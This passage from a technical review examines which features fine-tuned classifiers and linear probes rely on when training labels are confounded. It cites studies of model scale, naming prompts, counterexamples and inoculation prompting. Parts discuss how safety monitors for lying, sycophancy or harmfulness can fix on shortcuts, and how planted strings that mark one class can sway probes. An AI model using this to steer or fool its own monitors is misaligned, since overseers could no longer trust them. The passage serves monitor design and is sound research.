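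The affected features usually overlapped more in the activations, but many overlapping pairs showed no such effect, and the researchers couldn't find what determines it. The overlap may make one direction of the confound easier to learn than the other, as in the gap between 10.1 and 2.9 above. This doesn't affect which feature the probe relies on, because the probe's features are fixed. But fine-tuning changes the model's activations, and the model may build on what the two features share in one direction and on what separates them in the other. Some of the reversals could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

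For a sycophancy classifier, this means a developer can't rely on a test of the opposite confound. Suppose all the flattering replies in her data are confident and all the honest ones are hedged. Her model may learn hedging instead of sycophancy, even if someone has shown that a model fine-tuned on hedged flattery and confident honesty learns sycophancy.

### Where the probe reads

The derivation works for any activation, so a probe's ranking depends on which activation the developer records. Averaging over the passage favours features that affect every token. Suppose that in a passage of 200 tokens, Spanish and a planted string each shift the tokens they occupy by the same distance. The average keeps the full shift from Spanish but only 1/200 of the shift from a one-token string. After squaring, the string has 1/40,000 of the strength of Spanish. The real difference is smaller because tokens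 after the string can hold some trace of it through *attention*, the operation by which a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A fine-tuned model computes its answer from the activation at the last token, not from an average over the passage. Attention can bring information about a single unusual string to that token without diluting it, however long the text is. This would explain why planted strings are so much stronger under fine-tuning, but the researchers offer it as an intuition and did not establish the mechanism.

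A feature's activation difference predicts its strength under fine-tuning better when measured at the *decision token*, the last token before the answer, than when averaged over the passage. The correlation is 0.85 at the decision token and 0.63 for the passage average. By the same rough calculation as before, this means that the two rankings put about 83% of feature pairs in the same order, up from about 72%. The advantage also appears when the activations come from another model. Decision-token probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters correlated with the fine-tuned ranking of Qwen3-1.7B at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for passage-averaged probes on the same models.

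The two probes differ in both position and input. The decision token comes after the passage and the question about categories X and Y, while the passage-averaged probe uses the passage alone. The decision token's closer match to fine-tuning could come from its position, the question, or both. Either way, a developer who wants to predict what fine-tuning will learn with little compute should probably probe the decision token. That probe isn't obviously safer as a monitor, because a probe that behaves more like a fine-tuned model may also respond more strongly to a stray string that happens to mark one class.

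Most features rank about the same at every layer, but a few move a lot. Language is fairly strong in the early layers, drops sharply in the middle ones, and reaches the top near the end. Argumentative structure is among the strongest features only in the middle layers, and code becomes weaker in the later ones. A natural reading is that the middle layers represent content in a form that depends less on the language, while the last layers prepare the next word, which has to be in the right language.

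A developer who suspects that language is the shortcut could therefore try a probe on a middle layer. This helps only if she is right about the shortcut, and it helps little with most safety-relevant features. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI rank near the bottom at every layer, though harmfulness and refusal move more in the middle layers.

### Forecasting reliance before fine-tuning

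The contests compare a probe and a fine-tuned model after training both on the same confounded labels. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, took a different approach and asked whether measuring each feature separately would predict which one a fine-tuned model uses. They called the ease of learning a feature its *extractability*, and measured it with *minimum description length*. Imagine sending someone the feature's labels for texts that they already have. You train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, the whole transmission takes few bits. The relative extractability of the intended feature $t$ against the spurious feature $s$ is

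$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)},$$

where MDL is the number of bits, so a higher ratio means that the intended feature is easier to learn.

The first experiments used a small network and sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned to use the intended feature perfectly when 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 but no 1. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network failed even when a large share of the training examples contained the spurious feature alone.

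Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious one was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of such counterexamples at which the model reached an almost perfect score. This share fell as relative extractability rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The correlation between relative extractability and the average test score was 0.79 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2, but only 0.14 for a network that used pretrained word vectors without a pretrained language model.

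When the intended feature was easier to extract, the models used it even when it was perfectly confounded with the other feature and there were no counterexamples. This agrees with the contests, in which the stronger feature usually wins whether or not it is the intended one. The later contests also tested counterexamples by adding one complete conflict cell labelled by the weaker feature. Classifiers then got the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. They failed systematically when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

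Lovering and colleagues could forecast fine-tuning from a probe, while the passage-averaged probe does so only weakly, because the two probes measure different things. They trained their extractability classifiers without freezing any of the model's weights, so extractability is closer to how quickly fine-tuning learns a feature than to what a linear probe can detect. It is therefore less surprising that fine-tuning on each feature separately predicts the result of fine-tuning on both. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not show that extractability causes reliance, which an experiment could test by first training the model to represent the weaker feature better.

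Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used a linear probe on frozen activations, and it predicted generalization after fine-tuning well. They asked which of a model's existing facts it can build on when it learns something new, rather than setting two features against each other. They took a known relation, such as the one from places to continents, and replaced its answers with random animal names, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab" and for every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places without mentioning continents, then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

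They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each relation, they also fitted a linear probe to the model's activation before fine-tuning, at the last token of the subject (here, the place name), and measured how accurately it predicted the original answer. Within each model, relations with higher probe accuracy were much more likely to generalise, with Pearson correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects occur in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original facts.

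Recall was a weaker predictor. Its correlation with generalisation was 0.63 to 0.74, but fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. All the fine-tuned models got every training subject right, so the ones that failed on new subjects had apparently memorised the pairs. A model can thus recall a fact reliably and still be unable to base a new rule on it.

The researchers also checked whether the fine-tuned model's wrong answers matched the probe's top three guesses. If the model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, they translated this back to Asia and looked for Asia among the probe's guesses for Munich. The probe's top guesses included the wrong answer in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's top guesses included it in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So fine-tuning seems to build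 on some of the same structure that the probe reads, although most errors had other explanations.

This fits with the weak agreement in the contests, because the two experiments measure different things. Mehri and Schütze show that a linearly readable property is a good basis for fine-tuning when nothing else explains the labels. In a contest, both properties may be easy to read, and the result depends on which has the larger effect where the model forms its answer. Their probe also reads a single relevant token, so averaging doesn't dilute the information. They did not test lying or sycophancy, and those features may have no single relevant token like "Munich".

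### Training every weight or only the last layer

A linear probe is equivalent to replacing a network's last layer and leaving the rest alone. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared this with full fine-tuning more directly by training pretrained image networks both ways and testing them on unfamiliar kinds of image. For example, they trained a network to recognise bears using images of black bears and sloth bears, then tested it on brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar kinds of image, averaging 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probing, but less accurate on the ten unfamiliar test sets, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%.

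They explain this with a two-layer linear model. For example, suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, which only needs to be multiplied by 2. In the training data, $x_2$ is always zero. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed, learns the multiplier 2, and is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of zero and changes the feature and the multiplier together, but only the feature's weight on $x_1$ changes because $x_2$ is always zero. Training with very small steps ends at a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature $1.6x_1 + x_2$. The output is then about $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

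Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to starting with a poor last layer, so they fitted that layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This gave the best results on both familiar images (85.7%) and unfamiliar ones (68.9%). Plain fine-tuning did better than probing when the test images closely resembled the training images. Their theory predicts that probing will do better only when the pretrained features are good and the data change a lot.

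Probes are not necessarily safer against confounds. A polar bear is unfamiliar, but it doesn't carry a cue that points to a different label, as Spanish prose does. With confounded data, preserving the pretrained features also preserves their relative sizes, so if the language feature is larger, the probe will rely on it. Fine-tuning may also distort features less in a language model that answers with a letter, because its last layer comes from pretraining. But nothing in that layer connects the letter X with code, so some distortion is still possible.

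If a developer does have examples from the conflict cells, retraining the last layer can help a lot. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks trained on data with spurious correlations and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Two of their tasks used BERT on text. In one, the model detected toxic comments, and the groups depended on whether a comment mentioned, for example, a religion or gender. In the other, it judged how two sentences were related, and negation words were a misleading cue for contradiction.

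| Task | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

So BERT, like the image networks, had learned more about the intended features than its answers showed. In the earlier algebra, if the examples are balanced, with all four cells appearing equally often and labeled for code, the difference between the class averages is $b$ instead of $a + b$. English code then scores +0.2 and Spanish prose −0.2, so the simple probe classifies both correctly. The margins are small because $a$ and $b$ overlap, and a probe that corrects for this overlap could do better. With perfectly confounded data, the developer has no balanced examples,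 and retraining the last layer would produce the same shortcut.

Even good data has a limited effect when a network's activations are frozen and only its last layer is trained. Image networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed shape in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on a version of ImageNet without the usual textures, and the figure rose to 34%. Another team had trained the entire network on that version and reached 81.4%. That network started from random weights, so fine-tuning a pretrained one might give a figure in between.

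## Experiments that vary model size or pretraining

The contests in the previous section used Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the models most developers deploy. A developer with a larger model needs to know whether it would rely on the same features, and whether pretraining on more text leads a model to rely on better ones.

### The ranking on other models

The same researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four other open models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B come from the same generation as Qwen3-1.7B, and the 32B model has about 19 times as many parameters as the 1.7B model. Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different developer and splits text into tokens differently, and OLMo-2-7B was trained on different text.

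Linear probes ranked the features almost identically on all of these models. Each new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the Qwen3-1.7B ranking. By the rough calculation used earlier, about 95% of feature pairs are in the same order. The fine-tuned rankings agreed less well, with correlations of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. By the same calculation, 81% to 88% of pairs are in the same order.

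Much of the probes' stability probably comes from averaging over each passage, which favours features that run throughout the passage in any model. A developer who moves a passage-averaged probe from a small model to a large one should therefore expect it to rely on the same shortcuts.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.82 within the Qwen3 family is only weak evidence of an effect of size. With 100 pairs and 37 features, each feature appears in only five or six pairs on average, and repeating the fine-tuning on the same data sometimes changes which feature wins. The researchers also warn that these correlations have wide uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are much smaller than Qwen3-32B but differ from Qwen3-1.7B nearly as much.

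It is also unclear whether the check used all 37 features or the researchers' earlier set of 21, because they state both in different places. The smaller set lacks many of the safety-relevant features, so we would learn much less about monitoring from a check on it.

Even across all 37 features, the rank correlation can stay high when some rankings change in ways a developer would care about. If the four weakest features each moved up eight places, overtaking the next eight, the correlation between the old and new rankings would still be 0.95. To find out whether larger models rely more on lying or harmfulness, researchers have to look at those features separately.

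### Safety-relevant features at 27 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, using the same passages and training procedure. Under fine-tuning, all the safety-relevant features were stronger than in Qwen3-1.7B. Harmfulness gained clearly and became more competitive with ordinary features. The others gained less, and most stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Results from passage-averaged probes changed less between the two models than results from fine-tuning.

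The researchers' text doesn't give these gains in nats, so it's hard to judge how often a safety-relevant feature would now win. But a gain can be useful even if the same feature still wins. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding one conflict cell to the training data usually failed when the intended feature was more than about 12.7 nats weaker than the shortcut. If lying trailed language by 15 nats and a larger model cut this to 11, language would still win on perfectly confounded data, but adding the cell might now work. This assumes a similar threshold at 27B, which is uncertain. A naming prompt also works better at 27B, including for lying.

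Qwen3.6-27B differs from Qwen3-1.7B in more than size. It belongs to a newer generation, and Vicentino describes it as reasoning-tuned in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*. Developers often train chat models to recognise harmfulness, so the larger gain on harmfulness could come from that training rather than from the extra parameters. Qwen3-32B would be a better comparison because it belongs to the same generation as Qwen3-1.7B. Running the safety contests on Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 32B would show whether the gains rise steadily with size.

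### How much text before a model prefers the deeper feature

Researchers can study the effect of pretraining text more directly by training their own models, as Warstadt and colleagues did in their 2020 study of RoBERTa. They also built a test called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, which pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 confounded tasks.

| Linguistic features | Surface features |
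|---|---|
| The main verb ends in "-ing" | The sentence contains "the" |
| The sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | The sentence begins with "the" |
| The sentence has an adjective | "The" comes before "a" |
| The sentence is like "Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep" | The sentence is longer than a set number of words |
| | The sentence is in title case |

In one task, every training sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" contains "the", and no other training sentence does. The test sentences reverse this. They also come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising sentence patterns from training.

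Each result is a *linguistic bias score*, the correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature predicts. If the two classes are equally common and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is

$$2a - 1,$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that follow the linguistic feature. A model that follows it 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one that follows the surface feature 90% of the time scores −0.8. Unlike the feature difference in nats, this score doesn't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one if both give the same answers. A score near zero is also ambiguous. The model may be following each feature half the time, or using neither.

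Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each feature on its own, and dropped the combinations that failed. Nearly all models passed, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction poorly. So when a model followed the surface feature in the main tests, it was also able to learn the linguistic one.

On perfectly confounded data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the released RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training data with counterexamples, in which the label followed the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one.

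| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly at 0% |

More pretraining made the models easier to correct well before it changed which feature they chose by default. When the linguistic feature was an irregular verb and the surface feature was title case, the released model needed only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. For a developer who can find a few counterexamples, how easily the model can be corrected may matter more than what it does on perfectly confounded data.

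The result also depended heavily on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but title case was a very strong shortcut. *More Room for Language* (2024), which used the same test to study models that retrieve text, notes that length is generally the hardest surface feature to detect. This fits the findings of Lovering and colleagues, who could predict a model's choice from how easily it learned each feature.

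The released model usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label. A plausible reason is that a model learns from billions of sentences that "the" has little effect on a sentence's meaning, but has no similar reason to ignore a rare cue. Qwen3-1.7B learned from far more text than RoBERTa, yet it strongly favours leetspeak (digits in place of letters) over lying. So a preference for grammar over the word "the" doesn't imply a general preference for meaning over surface form.

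Lying is also a harder feature than any in the test. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more text before they learn and prefer features that combine grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. Recognising a false claim requires all three, so 30 billion words isn't necessarily the point at which models start to prefer the features that developers intend.

### Training recipe and kind of text

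Later work with the test suggests that other things matter besides the amount of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly what a child hears by the age of 12 or 13. The competition used a reduced version of the test, which *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023) describes as five checks on single features and six tests of preference.

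Most models in the competition had negative scores, so they leaned towards surface features, as the small RoBERTa models had. Training on more text usually helped, but not always. An entry called ELC-BERT scored higher than Llama 2 on some pairs, even though Llama 2 was trained on trillions of words, thousands of times more text. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas a layer normally builds on the running result of the one before it. The two models also differ in size and training objective, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

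Another entry repeatedly selected new training sentences that resembled those to which a simple word-sequence model assigned the lowest probability. Compared with models trained without this selection, its models did better on standard tests of language understanding but worse on the preference tests. Good scores on standard tests therefore don't reliably indicate good feature preferences.

The kind of pretraining text also has an effect. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, found that models pretrained on speech addressed to children learned to prefer grammatical rules with about a tenth as much text as models pretrained on web pages or Wikipedia. This makes the last step in the RoBERTa comparison harder to interpret, because the released model was also pretrained on different kinds of text.

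### Depth and width in one model family

Mueller and Linzen also ran one of the better-controlled tests of model size. They used versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, that another team had pretrained on about 34 billion words of the same web text. The four standard versions had between 16 million and 220 million parameters. Each of the other versions differed from the largest of these in only one property, such as the number of layers or the length of its activation vectors.

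In one task, the models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The newt can sleep" into "Can the newt sleep?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary, and both rules fit every training example. The rules give different results for "The newt that has eaten can sleep". Moving the main verb's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Can the newt that has eaten sleep?", while the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary produces "Has the newt that eaten can sleep?" In a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, an incorrect rule based on the position of nouns also fit the training examples. Models generally reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test sentences within the first 500 training steps, so those sentences couldn't be used to tell which rule a model had learned.

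Larger models tended to choose the grammatical rule more often, but parameter count predicted this fairly poorly. Its Spearman correlation with how often the model moved the correct auxiliary in questions was 0.58. Its correlation with how often the model moved the correct noun in passive sentences was 0.43, which was not statistically significant.

Adding layers improved accuracy more than adding width. Mueller and Linzen fitted a line to accuracy against parameter count, rescaled to the same range, for models that differed in only one property. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 for wider internal layers, and 0.13 for longer activations. A wide model with four layers in each half had more parameters than a narrow one with 12, but it did only about as well on questions and significantly worse on passive sentences.

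Pretraining may explain why this result differs from that of Hermann and colleagues, who found that deeper networks were more biased towards the easily available feature. Their networks learned from confounded data with no pretraining. In T5, depth also affects what the model learns during pretraining, and extra layers may help it represent how clauses nest inside each other, which would make the grammatical rule easier to learn during fine-tuning. If so, depth helps when pretraining makes the intended feature more available, and may hurt when there is no useful pretraining.

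The experiment tested only grammar, and its largest model had 220 million parameters, far fewer than current models. Still, it gives developers good reason to treat adding depth and adding width as separate changes, since the balance between them can affect which features a model relies on even when the parameter count is the same.

### A shortcut that larger models do not outgrow

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found no benefit from model size in a different setting. They invented 20,000 people and gave each a surname and six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. The surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they chose the attribute at random. They trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about 10,000 of these people, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions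 about some of those 10,000 and to reply "I don't know" about people not in the texts.

As $\rho$ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data. They also refused less often to answer questions about people absent from that data. Larger models showed the same decline.

The loss of recall is surprising because, at $\rho = 0.9$, guessing from the surname alone would give the correct linked attribute at least 90% of the time. Gradient starvation and the refusal training may together explain it. Once the model can predict most answers from the surname, little error remains to make it memorise individuals. It then has trouble telling a known person from a stranger with the same surname, so it may refuse to answer about the known person and invent an answer about the stranger.

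Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over all known people, so they didn't separately measure the conflict cases, which are known people whose attributes differ from what their surnames predict. They found that a strong correlation between surname and attribute harms recall and refusal at every model size they tried. Their results don't show whether larger models follow the surname more or less often when it predicts the wrong attribute.

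The experiment's results on hallucinations (false answers that a model gives as if they were true) are more directly relevant to monitoring. Wang and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations with several measures of the model's confidence and with a linear probe on its activations. The AUROC of these methods fell as $\rho$ rose. The same happened when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model, on the invented people.

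A similar pattern appeared in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with real factual questions. Detection worsened the more often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, a rough indicator of a strong association. In the group with the most overlap, most methods barely beat guessing. Questions with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models.

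Their mathematical analysis gives a reason to doubt that more parameters would help. It considers inputs for which a cue predicts a label of +1 or −1 correctly 99% of the time. The average label for a positive cue is then

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98.$$

Wang and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions, that a model which fits its training data and generalises well gives an output close to 0.98 for such inputs, whether or not it has seen them before. A threshold on confidence therefore can't separate remembered facts from guesses. A model that only memorised its training examples would avoid this problem but be useless on new inputs. The proof covers kernel regression, a method that approximates extremely wide networks, so it applies only loosely to real language models.

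### Attention in larger models

A study of LLaMA, an older family of open models, seems to support larger models. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined *attention weights*, the numbers that set how much each word draws on each earlier word. They measured how much of a model's attention could be explained by three patterns that don't depend on what the words mean, in which a word attends to the first word of the sentence, the previous word, or itself.

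When model size increased from 7 to 13 billion parameters, the patterns explained substantially less of the attention in the deeper layers and slightly more in the second quarter of the layers, so they explained less overall. The result was similar from 13 to 30 billion. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Comparing a small pretrained model with a large chat model would therefore mix two opposing effects.

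Gao and colleagues' "trivial pattern reliance" measures attention patterns, which aren't features of the text, so it isn't reliance in the sense used here. They also didn't test whether changing the attention changed the output. A larger model could spread its attention over every word of a Spanish program and still label it by language. The result shows that larger LLaMA models process sentences less rigidly, but not which of two confounded features they would rely on.

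### What each comparison isolates

The experiments by Mueller and Linzen and by Wang and colleagues came closest to changing size alone, because they compared models trained on the same text. Neither size comparison included a model above 1 billion parameters. Studies of released models can include much larger ones, but with less control. For example, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* treats its results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because its researchers couldn't confirm that those models were trained on the data containing the suspected correlation.

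| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contests on Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 32B | Parameters, and possibly training details | Model generation, passages, procedure | Probe ranking almost unchanged; fine-tuned ranking changed somewhat |
| Feature contests on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B | Model family, pretraining text and parameters | Passages, procedure | Similar to the changes within Qwen3 |
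| Safety-relevant features on Qwen3.6-27B | Parameters and model generation | Passages, procedure | All gained under fine-tuning, but most stayed weak; probes moved less |
| Warstadt and colleagues, 1 million to 30 billion words | Amount of text, partly model size and kind of text | Fine-tuning tasks | More text favoured linguistic features |
| Mueller and Linzen, up to 220 million parameters | Depth and width | Pretraining text, fine-tuning tasks | Depth favoured grammatical rules more than width did |
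| Wang and colleagues, 100 million to 1 billion parameters | Parameters and strength of the correlation | Type of model, design of the invented data | Size did not prevent the loss of recall and refusal |
| Gao and colleagues, 7 to 30 billion parameters | Parameters | Model family, test sentences | Less content-free attention; no test of which feature wins |

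## Naming the intended feature during training

Moving to a larger model is an expensive way to change what a classifier relies on. A developer who knows which feature should decide the label can instead name it in an instruction added to every training example. The researchers who ran the feature contests on Qwen3-1.7B tested whether this *naming prompt* works when both features still predict every label.

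### The experiment

In the ordinary contests, the prompt contained only the passage and a question about whether it belonged to category X or Y. The naming prompt adds a definition of the categories. For numerical density, the model is instructed to classify the passage by how many specific figures it uses, "ignoring every other property of the text", and to answer X if the passage gives several concrete numbers, such as percentages, measurements or dates, and Y if it gives essentially none. The passage comes next, followed by the request for a single letter.

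A longer prompt might change the outcome regardless of its content, so the researchers compared each naming prompt with a neutral prompt that had the same structure but named no feature. They measured how far the classifier's log-odds moved toward the named feature. Either feature in a pair could be named, so the 663 pairs gave 1,326 combinations.

Fine-tuned models moved toward the named feature in the large majority of these combinations, including most of those where they had favored another feature, which are the cases a developer would want to fix. A model can move toward a feature and still favor another, and the researchers report the direction of the shifts rather than how often the favored feature changed.

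Some of the strongest features won less often when the instruction named them, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction backfired. Leetspeak, for example, already won almost all its contests, so it had little room to gain. Fine-tuning also varies from run to run, and a score near its ceiling is more likely to fall than to rise on a repeat measurement.

On Qwen3.6-27B, naming the intended feature worked well for all the safety-relevant features, even lying. However, better training in following instructions could explain this as easily as the extra parameters could.

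The labels fit both features just as well with the instruction as without it, so they don't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the instruction gives the named feature a head start. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, the classifier follows language in the conflict cells by about 4.4 nats after ten steps. Suppose an instruction to look for code has the same effect as starting the code weight at 4 instead of zero. The classifier then gets the training examples right from the beginning, so little error remains to increase the language weight. After ten steps, it follows code by about 3.1 nats.

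The head start from naming a feature depends on how well the model can follow the instruction before training. If a small model can't tell lies from true statements when asked, naming lying as the feature gives it no head start. This would explain why naming the feature worked for lying only in the larger model, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The researchers don't describe removing the instruction before the test. If it stayed in the prompt, part of the effect may come from the model following it during the test rather than from what the model learned in training. A developer who runs a monitor may not care, because she controls the prompt and can keep the instruction there.

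### Why the probe barely moves

To test whether naming the feature affects the passage-averaged probe, the researchers put the instruction before the passage, so that every token the probe averages could attend to it. The probe barely moved toward the named feature, and the passage tokens' activations barely changed. The researchers conclude that naming changes the model's answer but not its representation of the passage.

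The earlier derivation shows that naming the intended feature can help the probe only if it changes the activation differences between the two classes. If the instruction shifts every passage's activations by the same amount, the shift cancels when the probe compares the classes. With a difference of length 3 for language and 2 for code, naming code would have to lengthen the code difference by more than 50%, or shrink the language difference by more than a third, to make the code difference the longer one.

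The researchers' reading is plausible, but it combines passage activations from the frozen model with changed answers from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning with a naming prompt may also change how the model represents passages. Fitting the same probe to the fine-tuned model would show whether it does.

Another good test would be to train a probe on the frozen model's decision token, which comes after both the instruction and the passage. If the researchers are right, naming code should lengthen the code difference at that token or shorten the language difference. The probe should then switch to the named feature in many of the contests where the fine-tuned model does, while a probe on the passage tokens should not switch. If the decision-token probe did not switch either, the frozen model would not be picking out the named feature at all, and the effect would have to arise during fine-tuning.

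In such a test, the activation at the decision token may already encode the model's likely answer, because the naming prompt defines X and Y in terms of the named feature. A probe could then succeed just by detecting that answer. Swapping the meanings of the letters for half of the passages would prevent this, because the letter would no longer reveal the class.

### Exaggerating the weak feature

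A developer can also change the passages. The researchers tried making the losing feature more extreme, which they could do for 33 of the 37 features (text already in capital letters, for example, can't be capitalised further). For lying, they made every sentence a dramatic falsehood. One passage claims in a flat tone that underground engines, installed in 1812, cause the tides. A classifier trained on data that confounded lying with emotional tone still relied on tone, labelling this passage "not emotional" at 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

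Exaggeration moved fine-tuned models toward the weaker feature by about 3.7 nats on average. It moved the probe by only about 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Outrageous lies apparently move the averaged activations only slightly further than modest ones do.

For fine-tuned models, the average shift was 2.2 nats when the two features were far apart in strength and 6.7 nats when they were nearly tied. The winner changed in 58% of the near-ties, but this probably overstates the effect, because the researchers exaggerated whichever feature had lost the first time, and some of those features would have gained on a second run anyway. When the margin in a fine-tuned model was 10 to 30 nats, exaggeration never changed the winner.

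### Adding a third cell

Adding a whole conflict cell to the training data is a much stronger intervention. If the developer wants to detect code, she adds English code with label X to her Spanish code and English prose, and holds back the Spanish prose as a test. Across all 663 pairs, this moved nearly every classifier toward the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, which was enough to get the held-out cell right in 69% of cases.

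It may seem odd that this ever fails, since language alone no longer predicts the labels. But a classifier can still fit all three cells without relying on code alone, by giving label X to everything that is in Spanish or is code. For example, let $s$ be +1 for Spanish and −1 for English, let $c$ be +1 for code and −1 for prose, and suppose the log-odds for label X are

$$5s + 3c + 4.$$

A rule that mixes language and code gives Spanish code 12 nats, English code 2 and English prose −4, so it labels every training example correctly. It gives Spanish prose 6 nats, and so labels it wrongly. The English code examples rule out the pure language rule, but the code rule and the mixed rule both fit the training data.

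The mixed rule is a reasonable explanation for why the third cell fails systematically beyond the gap of about 12.7 nats mentioned earlier. The kind of shortcut also mattered, as the third cell barely moved the classifier when the shortcut changed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

### A few counterexamples

The researchers also added smaller numbers of examples from both conflict cells, again labelled by the weaker feature. In both fine-tuning and probing, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their fraction of the training data. Fifty counterexamples should therefore have about the same effect among 50,000 confounded examples as among 1,000. Warstadt and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their experiments on RoBERTa, because they swapped counterexamples into training sets of fixed size, so the number and fraction rose together.

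Gradient descent offers an explanation. After the first step in the starvation example, the classifier labels the confounded examples correctly with log-odds of 5 nats, an error of 0.0067 each. It labels a counterexample, a piece of Spanish prose, incorrectly with log-odds of 4 nats, an error of 0.98. The counterexample therefore affects the weights about 150 times as much as a confounded example does, so even a large number of confounded examples does little to offset it.

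This is encouraging for someone building a sycophancy detector. She may never find many cases in which her model gives a candid answer to a user who wants validation, but she could write some by hand, and collecting more ordinary data wouldn't weaken their effect. To write them, she needs to know what the shortcut is, whereas a naming prompt only requires her to know what she wants to detect.

### Inoculation prompting

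In *inoculation prompting*, the developer also adds an instruction to the training data, but it is an instruction to show a trait she doesn't want, and she removes it before using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers uses both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." during training and removed it afterwards, GPT-4.1 almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. When they instead told the model to use capitals during training, it spoke Spanish in normal case.

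The experiment was repeated on Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested with two neutral prompts. The table gives the share of answers that showed one habit without the other.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in normal case | English in capitals, told to be concise | Spanish in normal case, told to be concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
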